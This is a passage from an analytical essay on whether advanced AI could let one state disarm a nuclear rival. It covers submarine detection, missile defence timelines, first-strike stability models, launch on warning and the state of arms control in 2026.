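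Third parties protect a victim less if the attacker uses conventional or cyber weapons, because the attacker keeps its whole nuclear stockpile. A method that works against one country's submarines might also work against another's. A bystander that had just seen a nuclear power disarmed in an hour might decide to stay out of the war. Narang and Sagan warn that competition among several nuclear states makes uncertainty and miscalculation more common, so a third arsenal could also turn a war between two countries into a larger one.

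### Whether the threat of a strike would let a state dictate terms

Being able to carry out a disarming strike is different from being able to make other states obey. Goldstein and Salib think a state that had disarmed its rivals could demand tribute or annex large parts of the world. Winter-Levy is more doubtful. He points out that the United States did not use its nuclear monopoly in the 1940s to attack the Soviet Union, partly because its leaders thought the public would not tolerate an attack. The United States later lost wars in Vietnam and Afghanistan despite having far better technology.

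The monopoly is an imperfect comparison because the early American stockpile was small and the Soviet army could have overrun much of Western Europe in response. A state with a reliable disarming strike and thousands of warheads would be in a much stronger position. The later defeats show that a powerful state may not care enough about a war to use everything it has, but it might care enough about a contest for world dominance.

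Preble and Ruiz distinguish deterrence, which discourages an action, from compellence, which forces a state to do something. They think nuclear weapons are much worse at compellence than at deterrence, because few people would believe a threat to start a nuclear war over anything less than national survival. They cite Sechser and Fuhrmann's finding that states with a nuclear monopoly over their opponent succeeded in 16 percent of their attempts at coercion, while states without nuclear weapons succeeded in 33 percent.

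Those opponents, like a disarmed rival, had no nuclear weapons with which to retaliate. The comparison gives little support to the idea that a nuclear monopoly automatically produces obedience. It does not prove that nuclear weapons make coercion harder, because nuclear powers may make more ambitious demands. Bell and Macdonald's *How to Think About Nuclear Crises* (2019) contrasts this research with Kroenig's finding that superior states tend to get their way in crises.

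Part of the disagreement is about what counts as winning. In 1962 the United States had a large nuclear advantage, and the Soviet Union removed its missiles from Cuba. But Kennedy had agreed to remove American missiles from Turkey in return, even though Bundy had warned him that such a trade would undermine the allies' trust. The deal looked like a victory for superior force largely because Kennedy kept his concession secret.

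A state that wanted to coerce a rival with a disarming capability would also have to convince the rival that the capability was real. If the capability depended on secretly tracking submarines, revealing the evidence would help the rival fix the weakness. Keeping it secret would preserve the option to strike but give the rival no reason to concede. A large missile defence system would suit coercion better, because its owner could display it without making it useless.

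A state that led in AI could gain a great deal even if its rivals kept their nuclear weapons. Goldstein and Salib expect it could win more proxy wars, in which nuclear powers back opposing sides without fighting each other directly. In their view, a United States that lost the AI race would lose the ability to police the world but could still deter an invasion of its own territory. Winter-Levy offers North Korea as evidence that strength has limits. The United States and South Korea together have about 1,000 times North Korea's economic output, yet they have struggled to change its behaviour on matters it cares about.

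Coercion also requires a believable promise to stop. Schelling observed that a threat of massive destruction works only if the enemy expects to be spared when it complies. A government that gave up its nuclear weapons under threat would have little protection against the next demand. If it expected that demand to be for surrender, it might prefer to fight while it still had the weapons.

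## How fast an AI lead could outrun the defender's countermeasures

After the Berlin crisis of 1961, the Soviet Union took about two years to convince American planners that even a first strike could not spare the United States severe damage. It took more than a decade to make its submarines quiet. A state facing a rival with much better AI might not have that long. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Winter-Levy says the outcome depends on how fast AI progress turns into a military advantage and how fast the threatened state adapts. If the advantage comes faster, the defender is vulnerable for a time, even if it would eventually win the contest.

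Counting from the day the attacker starts work:

length of window = time until the defender notices + time it needs to respond − time the attacker needs to field its system

Suppose an attacker needs 18 months to launch a set of radar satellites. The defender notices after six months and spends six more covering the roads its mobile launchers use. It finishes six months before the satellites are up, so no window opens. Now suppose the attacker finds a better way to analyse sonar recordings it already collects, and puts it to use in two months. If the defender takes two years to notice and six months to respond, the window lasts 28 months.

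Winter-Levy thinks rapid gains in processing existing intelligence could leave a defender vulnerable for longer than an industrial build-up would. Rivals can see new sensors and interceptors, but they may not know that a navy has changed its software. The better software could still only analyze what existing sensors had recorded, which limits how much a software advance alone could achieve against quiet submarines.

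### Pimpale's timetable

Pimpale sets the scenario between 2032 and 2038. By then the United States and China both use AI agents in their armed forces and arms industries, but one of them is well ahead. Russia has no significant AI industry and appears mainly as a possible victim.

The size of the lead is the vaguest part of the argument. Pimpale estimates that the United States is currently seven months ahead of China and deliberately gives no figure for the 2030s. The lead could grow if governments started treating AI research as a military secret, because secrecy would limit the ideas that researchers now carry between companies when they change jobs. It could also grow because better AI speeds up work on the next generation of AI. Pimpale is unsure which country would be ahead, but thinks a longer race favours China because of its industrial capacity.

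The leading state uses its AI to design weapons, write their software and coordinate the projects. Each engineer directs many agents and does what they cannot, such as running experiments. This makes it feasible to pursue several huge projects at once, including satellites and drones to find submarines, interceptors in orbit, and more accurate missiles. Pimpale estimates that a state could achieve a disarming capability two to five years after gaining a sufficient lead. The state would need to be able to delay the defender's launch on warning, find or suppress most of the defender's submarines and mobile launchers, and intercept whatever was left.

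These times are Pimpale's own judgements, and the lower end is hard to reconcile with the rest of the essay. Pimpale estimates that missile defence alone would take three to five years to build. A state ready to strike after two years would have to do so without missile defence, or have started building it before gaining the AI lead.

Secrecy is a more serious difficulty. The strike Pimpale considers most feasible comes without warning in peacetime, when mobile launchers are in their garrisons and few submarines are at sea. Pimpale suggests that an attacker might hide some preparations by adapting communications satellites such as Starlink to work as radar, or by disguising orbiting nuclear weapons as a data centre in space. But Pimpale also says that missile defence makes the scheme viable and that nobody could disguise a constellation of interceptors. A rival would watch the constellation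 grow for years and would be very unlikely to leave its launchers in their garrisons all that time. An attacker could plausibly have either surprise or a large missile defence, but would struggle to combine them.

Pimpale still expects the state with better AI to win the countermeasure race, but whether it does depends on how much of the work of fielding a weapon consists of thinking.

### Why faster thinking may not mean faster fielding

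The computer designer Gene Amdahl pointed out in 1967 that speeding up one part of a job helps less and less as the remaining parts come to dominate. Amdahl's law puts this as a formula:

overall speed-up = 1 ÷ (1 − p + p ÷ s)

Here p is the share of the original time spent on work AI can speed up, and s is how many times faster AI makes that work. Suppose a satellite system takes ten years to field, with six years for design, software and analysis and four for physical tests, production and launches. If AI makes the design, software and analysis ten times faster, p is 0.6 and s is 10, so the whole project goes about 2.2 times faster.

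| What AI speeds up | Design and analysis | Physical work | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 6 years | 4 years | 10 years |
| Design, 10 times | 7 months | 4 years | 4.6 years |
| Design, 100 times | 3 weeks | 4 years | 4.1 years |
| Design, 10 times, and physical work, twice | 7 months | 2 years | 2.6 years |

Going from ten times to 100 times faster design saves about six months. Doubling the speed of the physical work saves two years.

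Some physical steps are hard to speed up. A navy would have to test a new sonar in the South China Sea in both winter and summer before trusting it there, because the background noise changes so much. Launch capacity is another limit. Putting 100,000 one-tonne interceptors into orbit would take 1,000 flights of a 100-tonne-capacity rocket, or nearly one a day for three years. Pimpale expects a new submarine to take five to seven years at best, even with AI doing nearly all the design and engineering, and considers mass production the greatest technical uncertainty in both submarine detection and missile defence.

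AI could shorten physical work too. Good simulations can replace some tests, engineers can run others in parallel, and better designs are easier to manufacture. Pimpale's scenario does not rely on advances in robotics. A superhuman AI running automated factories might reduce the four years in the example to one, but somebody would first have to build the factories. The fastest scenarios assume these factories already exist, and depend on that much more than on the AI's design skill.

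The same arithmetic applies to cost. Pimpale uses the accounts of two American launch companies, Rocket Lab and Firefly Aerospace, which spend 28 to 48 percent of their money on research and development, 21 to 22 percent on administration, and the remaining 31 to 51 percent on producing and flying rockets. If AI made research and administration free, total costs would fall by a factor of two or three. For the tenfold reduction that Pimpale thinks possible, production costs would also have to fall by between two-thirds and four-fifths.

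Pimpale points out that production costs include engineers' pay and parts whose prices cover the research and testing behind them. A star tracker, which tells a satellite which way it is facing, can cost more than $100,000 although its components may be worth only a few thousand. AI could therefore cut costs tenfold, but only if it transforms the suppliers as well.

### What AI can already do in research

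Nearly all the direct evidence about AI's research ability concerns software. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, measures the length of task that a model completes half the time, based on how long the task takes a skilled human. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that this length is doubling about every 3.6 months on tasks that are mostly software, and that public models now reach up to 27 hours on a new, harder set. Models do less well where success is a matter of judgement. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that METR's staff found none of the evaluations the models designed useful.

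AI is also speeding up AI development. METR estimates that Anthropic, a leading AI company, is making progress about twice as fast as it used to, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and guesses that AI accounts for about 80 percent of the acceleration (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026, *Q3.5 Timelines Update*). Outsiders cannot check these figures properly because Anthropic removed from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) most of the evidence that METR found most informative. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) stresses that METR saw no bottleneck or strong diminishing returns that would stop progress from accelerating further.

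A test by the research group Epoch AI gave a less impressive result. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) asked models to invent a training technique as good as one that people had recently published and the models had not seen. The best attempt achieved 15 percent of the human technique's gain, despite experiments that used thousands of dollars' worth of computing. The test covered only one technique. Its result is compatible with METR's doubling if AI does much of the coding while people choose what to try.

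Thomas Kwa, a METR researcher, applies Amdahl's law to this division of labour. If half of the original work is not coding and cannot be skipped, even infinitely fast coding can at most double the output. Some of Kwa's colleagues disagree with his modelling.

These results apply fairly directly to cyber attack, sonar processing, image recognition and guidance software. They apply less to designing a satellite or an interceptor, because Pimpale finds that current models make frequent errors when they reason about physical objects. They give almost no indication of how fast a country can build and test such things. An AI researcher can test a new training method on a computer, but a sonar engineer eventually has to test at sea, with a ship and a submarine, in suitable weather.

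The software results do affect when a dangerous lead might appear. Lifland and colleagues now expect AI in 2027 that a company would prefer to the world's best human researchers, unless there is a deliberate slowdown. If that immediately gave one state a sufficient lead, Pimpale's two to five years would end between 2029 and 2032, before the scenario in the essay has properly begun. A rival that started designing a new submarine in 2027 would probably not have it by then, but it could have taken many simpler precautions.

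### The defender's head start

The table sets Pimpale's times for the attacker's main projects beside possible responses.

| Attacker's project | Time to field | Defender's response | Time to field |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satellites to track mobile launchers | At least 1–2 years | Covered roads and decoy launchers | Weeks to months |
| Network to find submarines | 2–4 years | More of the existing submarines at sea | Days to weeks, if boats and crews are ready |
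| | | Quieter submarines of a new class | At least 5–7 years |
| Defence against a weakened retaliation | 3–5 years | Stored warheads loaded on existing missiles | Weeks to months |

*Times for sending submarines to sea and loading warheads are rough guesses. The others are Pimpale's.*

The defender's quick responses mostly use equipment it already has or could make without advanced AI. Some of them work only temporarily. Submarines sent to sea together need maintenance at the same time, so a navy that doubled its patrols for several months might later have very few boats available. Decoys and covered roads last longer, but the attacker can work on ways to see through them.

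Building more warheads is slower. According to Pentagon estimates cited by Pimpale, China went from a little over 200 warheads in 2020 to about 600 in 2025, or nearly 80 more a year, and could have 1,000 by 2030. If 1 percent of the arsenal survived a first strike, growing from 600 to 1,000 would raise the number of surviving warheads from six to ten. Raising the survival rate to 5 percent would leave 30 of the existing 600. New warheads help most when they also add places that an attacker has to search or hit.

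Pimpale accepts that a larger arsenal would protect a lagging state at first but expects this to stop working. In past arms races, both sides paid similar costs and eventually agreed to limits when the expense became too great. AI would make weapons cheaper for the leading state alone, so that state could keep building after its rival had run out of money. The argument is sound if savings on weapons are as large as Pimpale expects. But if the savings came from research and administration alone, they could be only twofold or threefold, and a defender whose missiles cost far less than the means of stopping them would still be ahead.

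*Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* assumes much more powerful AI than Pimpale does, perhaps enough to put one state's weapons decades ahead. It compares such a lead to the United States having a modern intercontinental missile in the mid-1950s, when the Soviet Union still relied on bombers. The United States would have been strongly tempted to strike before the Soviet Union could build anything else. In reality, each side developed new weapons slowly enough for the other to respond.

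Even so, the essay argues that a state probably could not disarm a major rival just by finding and destroying its weapons. It argues that missile defence alone is also unlikely to work, partly because it would take too long to build. The Trump administration estimated three years for Golden Dome. The essay calls this optimistic, and says even three years would give a rival time to add warheads or sabotage the project. The Pentagon's current plan runs to 2035. The essay describes a first strike combined with missile defence as more plausible, because the defence would have to stop only the weapons that survived the strike.

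Its main conclusion is that a nuclear arsenal gives a state time to improve its AI and make its forces harder to destroy, which in turn gives it more time. A state that cannot develop or use advanced AI gains little from the delay and eventually loses its independence.

### One state far ahead

When only one side has very good AI, its ability to find its rival's nuclear forces improves more than the rival's ability to hide them. The leader can test its sensors against every disguise it can think of, while the rival has to guess what those sensors can detect. The leader also has the best chance of keeping a breakthrough secret.

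Russia is the obvious example of a large nuclear power that could fall far behind in AI. According to the essay, its warheads would protect it for some time, but its economy and conventional forces would become obsolete, eventually leaving it vulnerable to political collapse. The state leading in AI might also take many small steps, such as deniable cyber attacks on industry, each too minor to justify nuclear war, though by the essay's own account nobody can predict which step would provoke one. A nuclear stockpile is poor protection against slow economic decline, but this is a different danger from a disarming strike, and North Korea has kept its independence with a tiny fraction of its opponents' wealth.

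Russia could probably rely on its existing stockpile for several years, because even a very advanced rival would need time to build what a strike required. Russia could not safely assume that the same submarines and launchers would be enough 10 or 15 years later. A country with one submarine at sea, or a few dozen launchers in a small territory, would have much less time, because the rival might need only a modest version of the system required against Russia and could finish it sooner.

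Such a gap is less likely if good AI remains available to everyone. Pimpale expects Russia to rely on freely available models several years behind the best, but the current gap is much smaller. According to Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*, Epoch AI found that the best open-weight model (one that anyone can download and run) scores about the same on cybersecurity as the top closed models from six to seven months earlier. A gap of many years would require a change, such as developers no longer publishing their models, although a state also needs a great deal of computing power to use a model for weapons research.

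### Two states a few months apart

A seven-month lead looks short next to a three-year construction time. If the leader started building as soon as it had a new level of AI, its rival would reach the same level with 29 of the 36 months left. The rival could then use equally good AI to study the unfinished system and plan its response. The side hiding its weapons gains more in this case, because the attacker has to build something large and succeed against every force, while the defender needs to save only some of its weapons.

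The state that leads in AI might not field its weapons first. In the earlier example, designing ten times faster produced a working system in 4.6 years. A rival that reached the same AI seven months later but did physical work twice as fast would finish after about 3.2 years. This matters for the United States and China because China's advantage is in manufacturing.

*Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* also concludes that an American attempt to disarm China would probably fail. China has fewer warheads and less developed forces than Russia, but it has its own AI industry. It could automate its factories and develop new weapons quickly enough to keep Washington unsure whether a first strike would work.

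A lead that stays the same in months can become more dangerous if progress speeds up. At METR's current doubling rate, a model seven months behind can handle software tasks about a quarter as long as the leader's. If the doubling time fell to one month, a model seven months behind could handle tasks less than a hundredth as long. The leader could then make several discoveries before its rival understood the first. Winter-Levy expects governments to move much more slowly than the technology, because they would still have to test a new capability, rewrite their plans and persuade their leaders to use it. The defender's bureaucracy would be slow too, though putting existing submarines to sea takes less reorganisation than planning a disarming strike.

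A defender could rely on its existing stockpile while it prepared better countermeasures. China would have the most to do, since its submarines are noisier than American or Russian ones and its mobile launchers usually stay in their garrisons. The main danger is that a rival could secretly improve its software enough to find several kinds of Chinese weapons before China knew it had to move them.

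### Several states with equally mature AI

If several states eventually have AI so advanced that more research brings little improvement, none of them can count on a surprising invention. The outcome of the contest then depends on physics, geography and industry.

Hiding would probably keep its advantage in the open ocean, where a quiet submarine's signals fade into natural noise. It would also work well on land in a country with room for long covered roads and many decoys. Silos would remain easy targets. Missile defence is harder to predict because cheap interceptors would face cheap decoys, and much would depend on whether lasers could tell the decoys from warheads. Stefanick's optimistic forecast for missile submarines fits this case best because it assumes roughly parallel progress.

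However, today's stockpiles would not be enough. Sensors that came close to the physical limits might easily find a submarine designed before 2020, so its owner would have to replace or modify it. A state with mature AI could do this, provided it began before its rivals finished their sensors.

States with equally capable AI would still differ in how well they could hide their nuclear forces. China has far more land to hide launchers in than North Korea, and the United States can spread its submarines across two oceans. Britain would need more than one submarine at sea to have a comparable margin of safety, and it might be able to afford this if construction became cheaper. The largest powers could therefore remain safe from one another while smaller nuclear states had to spend much more of their income to stay safe from the largest powers.

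## How states act when they doubt their own retaliatory forces

A state that wrongly believes its rival can disarm it may act as it would if the belief were true. It may put its missiles on higher alert, authorise more people to launch them, or attack the rival's AI programme. MAD can therefore break down while both sides are still able to retaliate.

### The 2018 RAND study and later arguments

In 2017 RAND held three workshops with nuclear specialists and AI researchers on how AI might affect the risk of nuclear war by 2040. Geist and Lohn's *How Might Artificial Intelligence Affect the Risk of Nuclear War?* (2018) concluded that the effect depends at least as much on what rivals believe about AI as on what it can do. They wrote that a system for tracking mobile launchers "needs only to be perceived as capable to be destabilizing".

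The participants disagreed about whether AI could find a rival's retaliatory forces. One group, mostly nuclear specialists, thought it could. Another, which included an expert on AI that generates convincing fakes, thought defenders could fool it. Governments would probably get similarly divided advice, and a cautious government would plan as if its forces could be found.

The study's participants agreed that the riskiest time would come just after AI gave a state a new capability, when errors and misunderstandings were most likely. If AI produced new capabilities every few months, one risky period might run into the next. The study contains little about superintelligence beyond the prediction that it would either save humanity or destroy it. That prediction leaves out the possibility that a state could control a superhuman AI and use it against a rival.

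More recent writers disagree about the technology, but most accept that states' beliefs about it matter. In a RAND collection, *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), the political scientist James Fearon argues that AI will not make a reliable disarming strike possible against a well-prepared nuclear power. Karl Mueller replies, in effect, that this may not be enough, because fear of such a strike could provoke an attack even if the strike were impossible. Sarah Kreps thinks the greatest danger is a long period in which nobody knows what rivals' AI can do, so a faster and more open race might be safer. Miles Brundage thinks speed is dangerous because it leads competitors to neglect safety.

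Rivals may also misread each other because they understand deterrence differently. *Waltzing into uncertainty* (Zatsepina, 2026) describes Russian deterrence as a continuous effort to influence opponents, in peace and war, by military and other means. AIs built on Western or Russian assumptions might misinterpret the other side's signals. This argument is conceptual and is not based on evidence about how Russia uses AI in nuclear decisions.

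The "window of vulnerability" scare offers some reassurance, because the false belief that American missile silos were vulnerable led the United States to build a costly new missile rather than start a war. But the United States still had its submarines and bombers, and years to respond. A government that doubted all its forces at once might be less patient.

### When striking first looks safer than waiting

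A small model shows how fear of an attack can make striking first look sensible. L1 is the loss a state expects if it strikes first, from whatever retaliation gets through. L2 is the loss it expects if its rival strikes first. If the state believes there is a probability p that the rival will attack, waiting costs it p × L2 on average. Striking first looks better when:

p > L1 ÷ L2

Daniel Ellsberg, then an economist at RAND, called this threshold the "critical risk" in *The Crude Analysis of Strategic Choices* (1960).

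Suppose a state would lose 20 cities if it struck first and 100 if its enemy did. Striking first would reduce its average losses only if the chance of being attacked were above 20 percent. If better AI cut the loss from striking first to 2 cities, that threshold would fall to 2 percent. A leader who saw a 5 percent chance of attack would expect to lose an average of 5 cities by waiting. The leader would therefore wait if striking first meant losing 20 cities, but striking would look better if it meant losing only 2.

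| State considering a first strike | L1 | L2 | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cannot reduce the retaliation at all | 100 | 100 | 100% |
| Can destroy most of its rival's forces | 20 | 100 | 20% |
| Can destroy nearly all of them | 2 | 100 | 2% |
| Is the weaker state, and could destroy very little | 95 | 100 | 95% |

A state's threshold therefore depends mostly on how well its rival's forces can survive. Ellsberg warned that if American forces were very vulnerable, even an ambiguous sign of an American attack could make a Soviet strike look rational. The weaker state in the last row has little to gain from striking first, but it knows its rival might strike on even a faint warning of attack.

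#### How fear spreads

*The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack* (1958), which became a chapter of *The Strategy of Conflict* (Schelling, 1980), analyses how two sides' fears interact. Thomas Schelling imagines going downstairs at night with a gun and meeting an armed burglar. Both would prefer the burglar to leave quietly, but each might shoot because he thinks the other is about to shoot in self-defence.

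Schelling found that two rational and fully informed opponents would not frighten each other into war step by step. Suppose each side has a 5 percent chance of attacking through error or irrationality, and both know this. If each would strike first only when the chance of being attacked exceeded 20 percent, neither has a reason to strike, and each can see that the other has none. If one side's threshold falls to 2 percent, the 5 percent risk is enough to make it attack. Its rival can work this out, so the rival's estimate of the chance of attack jumps from 5 percent to near certainty, and it would strike first even if its own threshold were 95 percent.

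A gradual spiral needs something more, such as nervousness or an imperfect warning system. A state that feels in greater danger may accept weaker evidence that an attack has begun. This makes it more likely to fire on a false alarm, which puts its rival in greater danger, and the rival may then accept weaker evidence too.

#### What the model leaves out

The model leaves out the people a first strike would kill in the other country and any other nuclear powers that might respond. It includes only two choices, although a frightened government could also send submarines to sea, negotiate or give way. It also doesn't specify a time period. A 1 percent chance of attack each year adds up to nearly 10 percent over ten years, but a leader who waits can reconsider each year.

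Most importantly, the calculation treats L1, the loss from striking first, as known. Suppose the AI predicts a loss of 2 cities, but there is a 10 percent chance that it is wrong and the state would lose 100. The average loss from striking is then 11.8 cities, and the threshold for striking rises from a 2 percent risk of attack to about 12 percent. The leader who saw a 5 percent risk should now wait. Doubt about the AI therefore makes the stronger state more cautious, unlike the weaker state's doubt about its own forces, which makes that state less cautious.

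Ellsberg thought such a model was at most "a machine for asking useful questions". RAND's *A Calculus of First-Strike Stability* (Kent, DeValk and Thaler, 1988) later used a similar comparison to assess actual forces. For various American and Soviet arsenals, it compared how badly a side would fare if it struck first with how badly it would fare if it waited.

### What a worried state might do

#### Launch on warning

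If a state can fire its silo missiles before they are hit, a rival gains much less from attacking them. This raises the rival's L1, and so its threshold. But the state then risks firing on a false alarm.

Whether launch on warning makes a state safer depends on how likely an attack was. Suppose the policy removes the danger of a disarming strike but adds a 0.2 percent yearly chance of an accidental launch. A state that faced a 1 percent yearly chance of attack would cut its risk of nuclear war to 0.2 percent. If the chance of attack was only 0.1 percent, the policy would double the risk. A government that overestimates its rival's AI is likely to adopt launch on warning even when doing so makes nuclear war more likely.

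Geist and Lohn think Russia has already moved in this direction. Around 2000 it planned to rely on mobile launchers and scrap its large silo missiles. They say fear that the United States could find the launchers then led Russia to invest in the Sarmat, a silo missile that would probably have to be fired during an attack. Russia also had other reasons to want the Sarmat, including its ability to carry a heavy load past missile defences.

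#### Delegated and automatic launch

A government that fears a strike on its leaders can let officers launch nuclear weapons without its order, or build a system that launches them automatically. Either option makes killing the leaders less useful to an attacker. It also gives leaders more time to judge an uncertain warning, as the Soviet Perimeter system did.

A 2022 North Korean law calls for an automatic and immediate nuclear strike if an attack endangers the country's nuclear command system. The law does not make clear whether a machine or an officer would launch the strike. According to Russian media reports cited by Geist and Lohn, Perimeter still exists and uses some form of AI.

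Delegation increases the number of people who could start a nuclear war by mistake or on their own initiative. Automation replaces their judgement with software that nobody can test in a real war. If a system fires unless someone regularly cancels the launch, a broken link or a cyber attack that blocks the cancellation signal could also set it off. Its owner might publicise this risk to discourage hackers, but would then depend on every rival and criminal group being careful.

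Goldstein and Salib describe an even more desperate option, in which a weaker state threatens to detonate a stockpile of nuclear weapons on its own territory and cause a nuclear winter, a severe cooling of the climate. Missile defences could not stop this because the weapons would never be launched. However, most research attributes nuclear winter to smoke from burning cities, so explosions in a remote place might not cause one. The state would also poison its own land first, so the threat would be hard to believe unless its government expected to be destroyed anyway.

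#### Larger arsenals

Deploying more weapons can give a rival too many targets to destroy. Russia and the United States both seem poised to do this, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Nukes Without Limits*.

Adding vulnerable weapons can make an enemy attack more likely, however. Ellsberg considered an American proposal to put medium-range missiles in Europe. The missiles were unprotected, stayed in one place and took a long time to fire. The Soviet Union could easily destroy them in a first strike, so they would hardly raise the damage it suffered if it struck first (L1). But they would raise the damage it suffered if the United States struck first (L2). If L1 stayed at 20 and L2 rose from 100 to 125, the Soviet threshold for striking first would fall from a 20 percent chance of an American attack to 16 percent, which would make a Soviet attack slightly more likely.

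Ellsberg preferred submarines and hardened or mobile missiles because they were hard to destroy. He wanted to protect America's ability to retaliate without making an American first strike much more effective. Accurate modern missiles make this harder, since a missile that can survive an attack may also be good at destroying silos. When three states have large arsenals, a build-up aimed at one rival also alarms the other.

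#### Sabotage and preventive attack

A state might instead try to stop its rival from developing the dangerous AI. In 2025, Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed that the threat of sabotage could keep the peace, an idea they called "mutually assured AI malfunction". Under their proposal, a state that made an aggressive bid for sole dominance in AI could expect its rivals to sabotage the attempt, according to the summary in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, 2025).

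The threat of sabotage could discourage a state from secretly racing ahead in AI. Even a modest delay would help a rival that needed a few years to build quieter submarines. But a government cannot easily tell a bid for dominance from ordinary commercial research, and sabotage does little good if the leader keeps copies of its models elsewhere. If cyber attacks failed, the next step might be bombing data centres in a nuclear-armed country. Attackers might act covertly to avoid blame, which would weaken the threat of punishment, as Mueller notes in Kreps and colleagues' collection.

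The state leading in AI might also attack. In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Burdette and Demelash (2025) judge preventive war unlikely, but think a state is more likely to start one to preserve its own monopoly on AGI than to prevent a rival's. A state with a monopoly would be stronger than its rivals and might see its advantage shrinking. Its rivals' nuclear weapons would still be a powerful reason not to attack, unless its AI had already given it a way to counter them.

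Mueller describes three ways to avert such attacks: protecting AI facilities, threatening retaliation, and offering reassurance such as transparency or shared technology. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* likewise favours mutual restraint, assurance and resilience over threats against rivals' AI. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) proposes that the United States focus on withstanding whatever rivals' AI can do, without trying to win the race or slow it down. This is the least provocative course, but it works only if the countermeasures are ready in time.

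### Why winning the race might not bring safety

In a Lawfare essay, Goldstein and Salib challenge the idea that whoever wins the AI race will rule the world. They argue that if AI leaves nuclear deterrence intact, the winner cannot rule, because its rivals can still threaten to destroy it. If AI undermines deterrence, the world becomes more dangerous whoever wins. Threatened states will take great risks to keep their ability to retaliate, and if they fail, fear of retaliation will no longer discourage war.

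The argument is strongest for the period before the winner's advantage is complete. Even if the leading state were a democracy with no intention of attacking, unless its rivals believed that, they would keep their missiles on high alert. A false alarm in Russia or China could then trigger a launch that destroyed the leading state's cities.

It is less convincing about what would happen after one state had disarmed all its rivals. That state might face little danger of nuclear war, but the fate of everyone else would depend on how it behaved, so it would matter a great deal which state had won. AI could also weaken deterrence only partially. It might leave Russia's forces secure while exposing Pakistan's, or cast doubt on several arsenals without making a strike against any of them reliable. That uncertainty could produce many of the same dangerous responses without giving any state the benefits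 of victory.

### Agreements that protect retaliation

The 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty is the clearest case of two rivals agreeing to remain vulnerable. It let the United States and the Soviet Union defend two sites each, with up to 100 interceptors at each site, and banned nationwide defences and interceptors in space. A 1974 protocol reduced the limit to one site each. With so few interceptors, neither side could hope to stop even a weakened retaliation by the other.

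President George W. Bush announced in December 2001 that the United States would leave the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, and the withdrawal took effect in June 2002. Bush argued that the treaty prevented the country from defending itself against small missile attacks by terrorists or hostile states. Vladimir Putin called the decision a mistake but said it did not threaten Russia's security. He later cited it to justify new nuclear weapons.

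Kent and Thaler (1990), in *First-Strike Stability and Strategic Defenses*, found that limited American and Soviet missile defences could stop accidental launches and attacks by smaller countries without undermining stable deterrence. The deployment the United States was then planning seemed larger than stability allowed. The safe level would be lower if AI made first strikes more effective, because the attacker's defences would then face fewer retaliatory missiles.

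No similar treaty has protected submarines. During the Cold War, Soviet officials and some Western specialists proposed sanctuaries, areas of ocean in which neither side would hunt the other's missile submarines. The US Navy had little interest in giving up an area where it had the advantage. Sanctuaries would also be hard to police, and gathering submarines in a known area would make them easier to find if the agreement collapsed.

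Geist and Lohn suggest verifiable agreements to keep certain weapons away from mobile launchers on land. In RAND's model, an attacker would need three of the most powerful American submarine warheads, each flying for ten minutes, to be confident of destroying one moving launcher. An attacker firing cruise missiles from close by might need only one or two warheads. Distance therefore protects launchers, and inspectors can check where missiles are based more easily than what software a state has.

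In 2022 the United States committed itself to keeping a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to a presidential decision on nuclear use, and Britain and France made similar commitments. China joined the United States in a statement on human control of nuclear weapons in November 2024. If honoured, these commitments rule out a fully automatic response by the four countries. States can still use AI to find submarines or plan a disarming strike, however, so the commitments do not remove the fear that might make automatic retaliation attractive.

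#### Arms control since February 2026

The New START treaty limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed warheads each until it expired on 5 February 2026. Russia suspended its participation in 2023 but said it would respect the limits, and later offered to do so for a year after the treaty ended, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *The United States and Russia Can’t Give Up on Arms Control Now*. *New START Expires As U.S. Urges ‘Modernized’ Treaty* (Liang, 2026) reports that the United States let the treaty lapse without replying to the offer. The day after it expired, Thomas DiNanno, the State Department official in charge of arms control, told a conference in Geneva that a treaty with only one other nuclear power was no longer appropriate, RFE/RL reported.

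The presidents of China, Russia and the United States met in Shenzhen on 19 November and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. Their statement set out no steps towards limits, according to the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026). Xi Jinping did not repeat China's usual condition that the other two must first make deep cuts, which may leave some room for talks. That morning, Trump said a country needs only about ten nuclear weapons. Ten could be enough if they were certain to reach their targets, but a state that expected a first strike to destroy 99 percent of its arsenal would need 1,000 to have ten left.

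The next day Sergei Ryabkov, Russia's deputy foreign minister, said there were no grounds to expect formal arms control talks, either with the United States alone or with China as well. Kommersant's *Рябков* (2026) also reports that he thinks it rash to treat security as a matter of nuclear weapons alone when new kinds of weapons are appearing. He has a point, since limits on warheads would not cover sonar software or tracking satellites. Such limits would still help by restricting how many targets an attacker could hit. In the Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026), Daryl Kimball calls for the five older nuclear powers to freeze the size of their forces while they negotiate.

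### Whether a leading state would leave its rival's deterrent alone

A state far ahead in AI could decide not to pursue a disarming strike. In a 1960 essay, reprinted as *Reciprocal measures for arms stabilization* (2005), Schelling argued that cooperating with a potential enemy could improve a country's own military position. A rival confident that it can retaliate has less reason to fire on a doubtful warning or hand launch authority to a machine. In *The Strategy of Conflict*, Schelling concluded that a state might prefer not to have certain military capabilities.

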